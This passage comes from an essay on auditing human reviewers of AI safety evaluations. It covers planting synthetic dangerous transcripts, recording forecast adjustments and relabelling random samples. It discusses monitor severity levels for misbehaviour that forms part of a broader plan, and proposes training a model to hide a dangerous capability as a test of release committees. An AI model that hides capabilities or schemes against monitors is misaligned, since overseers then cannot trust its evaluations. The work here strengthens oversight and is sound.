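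There may be no real cases of the worst behaviour to compare. OpenAI's highest severity level is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and by September 2026 the monitor had assigned it only by mistake or in synthetic tests. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and none at severity 4. The zero is reassuring only if the synthetic tests represent a real plan well.

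### How often to plant cases

Planting cases makes dangerous transcripts more common in what reviewers read, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. Airports plant cases partly for this reason, but it also means that the measured detection rate applies only while the planting continues. If a developer plants many cases during one test week and then stops, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of dangerous transcripts afterwards than they did that week.

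It may be worth planting many cases permanently. Suppose transcript reviewers missed rare targets as often as the volunteers who searched pictures for tools, and had time for 3,300 transcripts:

| Share of planted cases | Real transcripts read | Share of dangerous cases found | Equivalent number read perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,267 | 70% | 2,287 |
| 10% | 2,970 | 84% | 2,495 |

The higher share of planted cases would be better, even though reviewers would read about 300 fewer real transcripts. But the picture searches are only a rough guide, so a developer should test different shares on its own reviewers.

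A check with planted cases should also count false alarms, because reviewers who expect to find more dangerous transcripts may flag more harmless ones. Reviewers might also mistake a real dangerous transcript for a planted one. They should therefore report every dangerous transcript in the same way, and someone else should remove the planted cases before anyone calculates a score.

A developer could also plant a whole model by training it to hide a dangerous capability, running the usual tests and giving the results to a release committee as though the model were a real candidate. The committee would pass if it looked further and overrode the low risk score. This is one of the few ways to check a release decision against a known answer. The developer could do it only occasionally, and the committee would have to believe the release was real to feel its usual pressures.

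### What to record

Reviewers' adjustments can be scored later only if someone writes them down before the outcome is known. For the calculator-hacking forecast, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's forecast before seeing the score | 15 per 100,000 |
| Automated forecast | 1.7 per 100,000 |
| Adjusted forecast | 10 per 100,000 |
| Reason | The simulated browser is unreliable; the previous model's rate was 11 |
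| How and when to measure the outcome | This version of the judge, on 100,000 replies from the second and third weeks after release |
| Decision | Release with extra monitoring |

The first entry shows how much the score influenced her. She moved from 15 to 10, or 38% of the way to the automated forecast. If 35 events follow, her adjusted forecast is much better than the automated one, but her original forecast was better still, by 9 units of log loss. Over many forecasts, the developer could learn whether its reviewers should give the score more weight or less.

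The developer can use reviewers' written reasons to compare different kinds of adjustment. For example, reviewers may be right when they point to a fault in a test but wrong when a number merely seems too high to them. Similarly, sales planners' large adjustments tended to help more than their small ones. The developer should choose the categories before it knows which adjustments worked.

An adjustment is almost impossible to check if it has no number. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model's responses to hard prompts about hate were safe 86.8% of the time, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributed the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A simulation also predicted an increase in made-up facts, but staff suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. Both explanations are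 plausible, and both make the model look safer. OpenAI gave no corrected figure for either, so nobody can measure how accurate they were.

The record also has to preserve the method of measurement. OpenAI included forecasts of disallowed content in its GPT-5.5 card, but said in its GPT-5.6 card that it couldn't fairly check them because it had changed the simulation so much. It forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the new simulation showed no significant difference between the two models on harassment, so most of that gap probably came from the change in measurement. A developer that keeps the old judge and the old replies can run both methods on the same material to see how much of a gap comes from the measurement.

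Outsiders could make their own forecasts and compare them with a developer's. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. But only the developer can measure what happens after release, so outsiders would need its figures to score anyone's adjustments, including their own.

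### Reviewing a random sample again

Specialists can check the reviewer's work on individual transcripts by relabelling a sample. The sample should include both labels she accepted and labels she changed. Suppose she reads 1,000 transcripts, changes the judge's label on 100 and accepts it on 900. Specialists find that 80 of the changes were right and 20 were wrong, so she has removed a net 60 errors.

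Checking only the labels she changed does not reveal the errors she left in place. Suppose the specialists also read a random 100 of the 900 labels she accepted and find 5 errors, which suggests about 45 in all 900. The judge then made about 125 errors, of which she corrected 80, and she added 20 of her own. Her adjustments cut the total from about 125 to about 65, but she missed more than a third of the judge's errors.

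The specialists shouldn't know the judge's label, the reviewer's label or whether the reviewer changed the judge's label. When dangerous transcripts are very rare, a random sample of transcripts whose "harmless" label the reviewer accepted will contain almost none, so the developer will have to rely on planted cases to estimate how many she misses.

A second committee could review a random sample of release decisions, including those where the first committee followed the scores. It would see the evidence but not the first committee's adjustments or decision. If the committees often disagree, at least one is unreliable, but they may share the same mistake even when they agree.
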